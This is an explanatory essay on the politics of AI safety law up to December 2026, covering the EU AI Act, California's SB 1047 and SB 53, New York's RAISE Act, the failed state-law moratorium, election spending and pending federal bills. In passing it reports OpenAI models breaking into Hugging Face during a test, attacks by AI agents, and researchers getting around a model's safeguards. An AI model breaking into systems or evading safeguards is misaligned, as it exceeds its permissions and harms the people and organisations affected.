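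ChatGPT probably made the final duties stronger. The European Parliament was still amending its version of the law when ChatGPT came out, and in June 2023 it added requirements for the models behind such products. That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed using codes of conduct for these models instead. In December, negotiators agreed on two levels of duty. Providers of general-purpose models generally have to document them, publish a summary of the training data and adopt a copyright policy. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The law presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. These duties began to apply in August 2025.

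Advocates and officials had made general-purpose AI part of the AI Act negotiations before ChatGPT was released, and mass campaigning played no obvious role. ChatGPT may have made the subject harder to drop, though this is an inference from the timing. If Europe had started a new law in response to ChatGPT, binding rules would probably have taken much longer, since the AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to entry into force.

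### California's two attempts

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most powerful AI models. Its official sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. Hinton, Bengio and Elon Musk supported it, while OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democratic members of Congress opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and, after Wiener made some of them, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Both houses passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

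Newsom objected that the bill selected models by their cost and size, when smaller ones could be just as dangerous. He asked a group of experts for advice, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047. Their final report, in June 2025, recommended more transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent evaluation. Wiener had introduced SB 53 that January, mainly to protect whistleblowers, and in July he expanded it to follow the report. Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

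| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million to train | Models above the same number of calculations, with the main duties for developers earning over $500 million a year |
| Preventing harm | Developers must take reasonable care to avoid catastrophe | Developers must publish a safety plan and follow it |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down | No such duty |
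| Independent audits | Every year | None |
| Reporting incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest fines | 10% of the cost of training computation, or 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

The shift from liability to transparency followed the experts' recommendations, but the removal of audits did not. Wiener's July version of the bill would have required audits from 2030, and legislators removed that requirement in September. Technology companies had fought audit requirements elsewhere, so their opposition is the likely reason. Anthropic endorsed the bill that month. Newsom then signed it, although training computation still determined which models it covered, which suggests that size thresholds had concerned him less than the duties attached to them.

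No single incident explains why the second bill succeeded. Advocacy groups sponsored both bills, and experts whom Governor Newsom trusted gave him terms he could accept. Wiener had also retreated from a large request to a smaller one, as in Robert Cialdini's experiments on concessions, but the experts' report could explain Newsom's signature just as well.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Its sponsors, Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, wanted to forbid the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that removed the prohibition, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and brought the text closer to California's SB 53. The signed version kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting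 incidents and takes effect on 1 January 2027. SB 53 had given Hochul a template that companies already found tolerable, and industry lobbying probably encouraged her to use it.

Illinois legislators took up the same subject in SB 315. As more states write their own rules, companies have more reason to want a single federal standard, which gives advocates of regulation bargaining power.

### The vote against a moratorium on state laws

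In May 2025 the House passed President Trump's tax and spending bill with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

The moratorium's opponents agreed on little else. Seventeen Republican governors defended states' right to govern themselves, and 40 attorneys general from both parties wanted to keep enforcing their laws. Children's groups worried about chatbots, musicians about imitations of their voices, and unions about jobs. AI safety groups also opposed the moratorium, but the risk of catastrophe was only one of many arguments against it.

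The Senate was less opposed to the idea than the count suggests. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had agreed with Ted Cruz on a five-year version of the moratorium with exceptions for children's safety and artists, but she abandoned the deal about a day later. Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, then voted with almost everyone else to remove it. Many of the 99 were therefore accepting defeat rather than expressing a long-held view. If Blackburn had kept to the deal, the vote might have been close.

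No focusing event preceded the vote. State officials used their access to senators, and outside groups added public pressure, but the record doesn't show which persuaded Blackburn. The coalition had an easier task than a coalition seeking a new law, because its members only had to agree that states should keep their powers, not on how states should use them.

The administration then tried to override state laws without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a December 2025 order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states, and a July 2026 Federal Trade Commission proposal that treated some state laws as already invalid where they conflict with federal rules. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one before any court ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Musk's company xAI. The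 lawsuits may have added pressure, but Colorado had already postponed the original law in 2025.

### Election spending on AI

Industry donors also tried to influence who would write federal rules. Leading the Future, whose backers include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investor Marc Andreessen, wants light federal regulation. Public First wants stricter rules but also has industry funding. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to a related non-profit, on condition that it did not spend the money on elections.

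Public First spent more than $63 million on the 2026 elections and Leading the Future at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Ten of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won, as did at least 41 of Leading the Future's 48. These success rates are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats. Some of its donors also spent heavily elsewhere. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts contributions from Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz at $116 million, mainly to Republicans.

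The two networks spent the most on the race of Alex Bores, who ran for Congress after sponsoring the RAISE Act. Sledge's analysis of official records puts their combined spending on his Democratic primary at $21.3 million, about two fifths of their total primary spending. NDTV Profit attributes $15 million to Public First and $8 million to Leading the Future. Bores lost in June, although more of this money supported him than opposed him.

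His defeat could have discouraged other politicians from writing AI laws, but it also hurt the winners. Brockman backed out of a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested. In Florida, Leading the Future spent more than $2 million to help elect Byron Donalds as governor, but he endorsed the kind of state rules its donors oppose. Money may still help an industry keep a bill from reaching a vote, an effect that studies of roll-call votes would miss.

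### The federal position in December 2026

On 29 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord on AI with President Trump at the White House. It provides for internal and external safety audits and leaves room for later regulation, but it is voluntary, the Associated Press reports. The companies' leaders had direct access to the president, and the summer's incidents and warnings probably gave both sides a reason to announce something. It is uncertain whether the accord reduced pressure for a law. Senate talks on a bipartisan bill had already stalled by the day of the signing, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

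Those talks involved John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes a draft under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test their products. It would also have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks. On 16 September a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute asked senators for mandatory standards and independent audits that would not override stronger state laws. The coalition's letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), shows that overriding state laws, a concession that might win over companies and Republicans, could lose the support of safety groups.

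| Proposal | Main content | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | Companies must be able to shut their systems down, and the Department of Homeland Security can order them to | In a House committee |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal) | The Energy Department tests advanced AI, including for loss of control | Not passed, although its sponsors pressed for a vote in September |
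| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | A pause in advanced AI development, a ban on superintelligence and a new federal department | In committees of both chambers |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Developers publish safety plans, undergo audits and report incidents, and the commerce secretary can suspend a model in an emergency | In the House, where Trahan is rewriting it |

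The kill switch bill would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have to report serious incidents within 15 days and could be fined $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) announced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. ControlAI and three other safety groups backed it, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*.

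The bill might not have covered the break-in that its sponsors cited. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies only to systems that companies offer to others. The break-in began during a test and involved an unreleased model. Lieu and Moran may have written the bill too quickly, or they may have had an older text written with a different danger in mind. The break-in's role in prompting the bill is clearer than its influence on the content.

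In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute says it is very unlikely that the government could use a kill switch fast enough to counter a cyberattack. He also fears that companies would do only what the official standard requires instead of competing on safety. Neither objection applies to the narrower aim of ensuring that a company can turn off its own system.

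The incidents of 2026 gave Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal a new argument for a vote on their testing bill, which they had already introduced in September 2025. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, quotes their claim that the attacks by AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger. Hawley also objects to rules that AI companies help to write. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that he rejected executives' requests for an exemption from competition law and proposed making developers liable for harm caused by agents they had designed recklessly.

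The bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would stop work on systems that took at least 10²⁵ calculations to train, about the level at which the EU begins to require risk testing. According to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, companies could not train or modify such systems, or release new ones, until the new department was fully staffed and had written safety rules. People who recklessly broke some of the bill's provisions could face 20 years in prison. Solender counted Sanders's promise to introduce the bill among the responses to Coxon's warning, although Sanders had suggested a ban a few days earlier. The warning may therefore have hastened the bill or won it more attention. There is no direct evidence that campaigns for a freeze affected the bill's text.

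The government had already restricted advanced models that year without a new law. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. The company could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around one model's safeguards. If that account is complete, a demonstration that reached officials before it reached the public was enough to prompt a binding restriction, because the department already had the power to impose one.

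### Prospects in the next Congress

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 House seats. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to support one. Overriding a Trump veto would take two thirds of each chamber. Even if every Democrat voted to override and nobody was absent, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

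Some Republicans may be willing to negotiate. Cruz told reporters he hopes the parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*), though he opposes moving the subject to a new committee. Moran co-chairs a new House caucus on AI safety, which has more than two dozen members. The caucus plans to help write bills and to advise Congress quickly when an AI system malfunctions, which could put a proposal in front of members while an incident is still in the news.

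State laws remain the main obstacle to a deal on the FRONTIER Act. The original bill would have barred states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on AI developers. On 19 November Lori Trahan proposed letting states keep stricter rules. Jay Obernolte, her Republican partner on the bill, had not accepted the change by the end of the month. Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected to their fourth-highest post, says he would reject a federal law that limited how strict state rules could be. A version that protects state laws may therefore pass the House more easily but attract fewer Republican senators.

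Bills on narrower subjects were further along. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on building permits that would also protect households from some of the electricity costs of data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). That month, a scandal over Nvidia's sales to China led members of both parties to seek tighter controls on AI chip exports. Several chip bills already existed, Johnson and the Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries both supported adding restrictions, and Congress could attach them to its annual defence bill.
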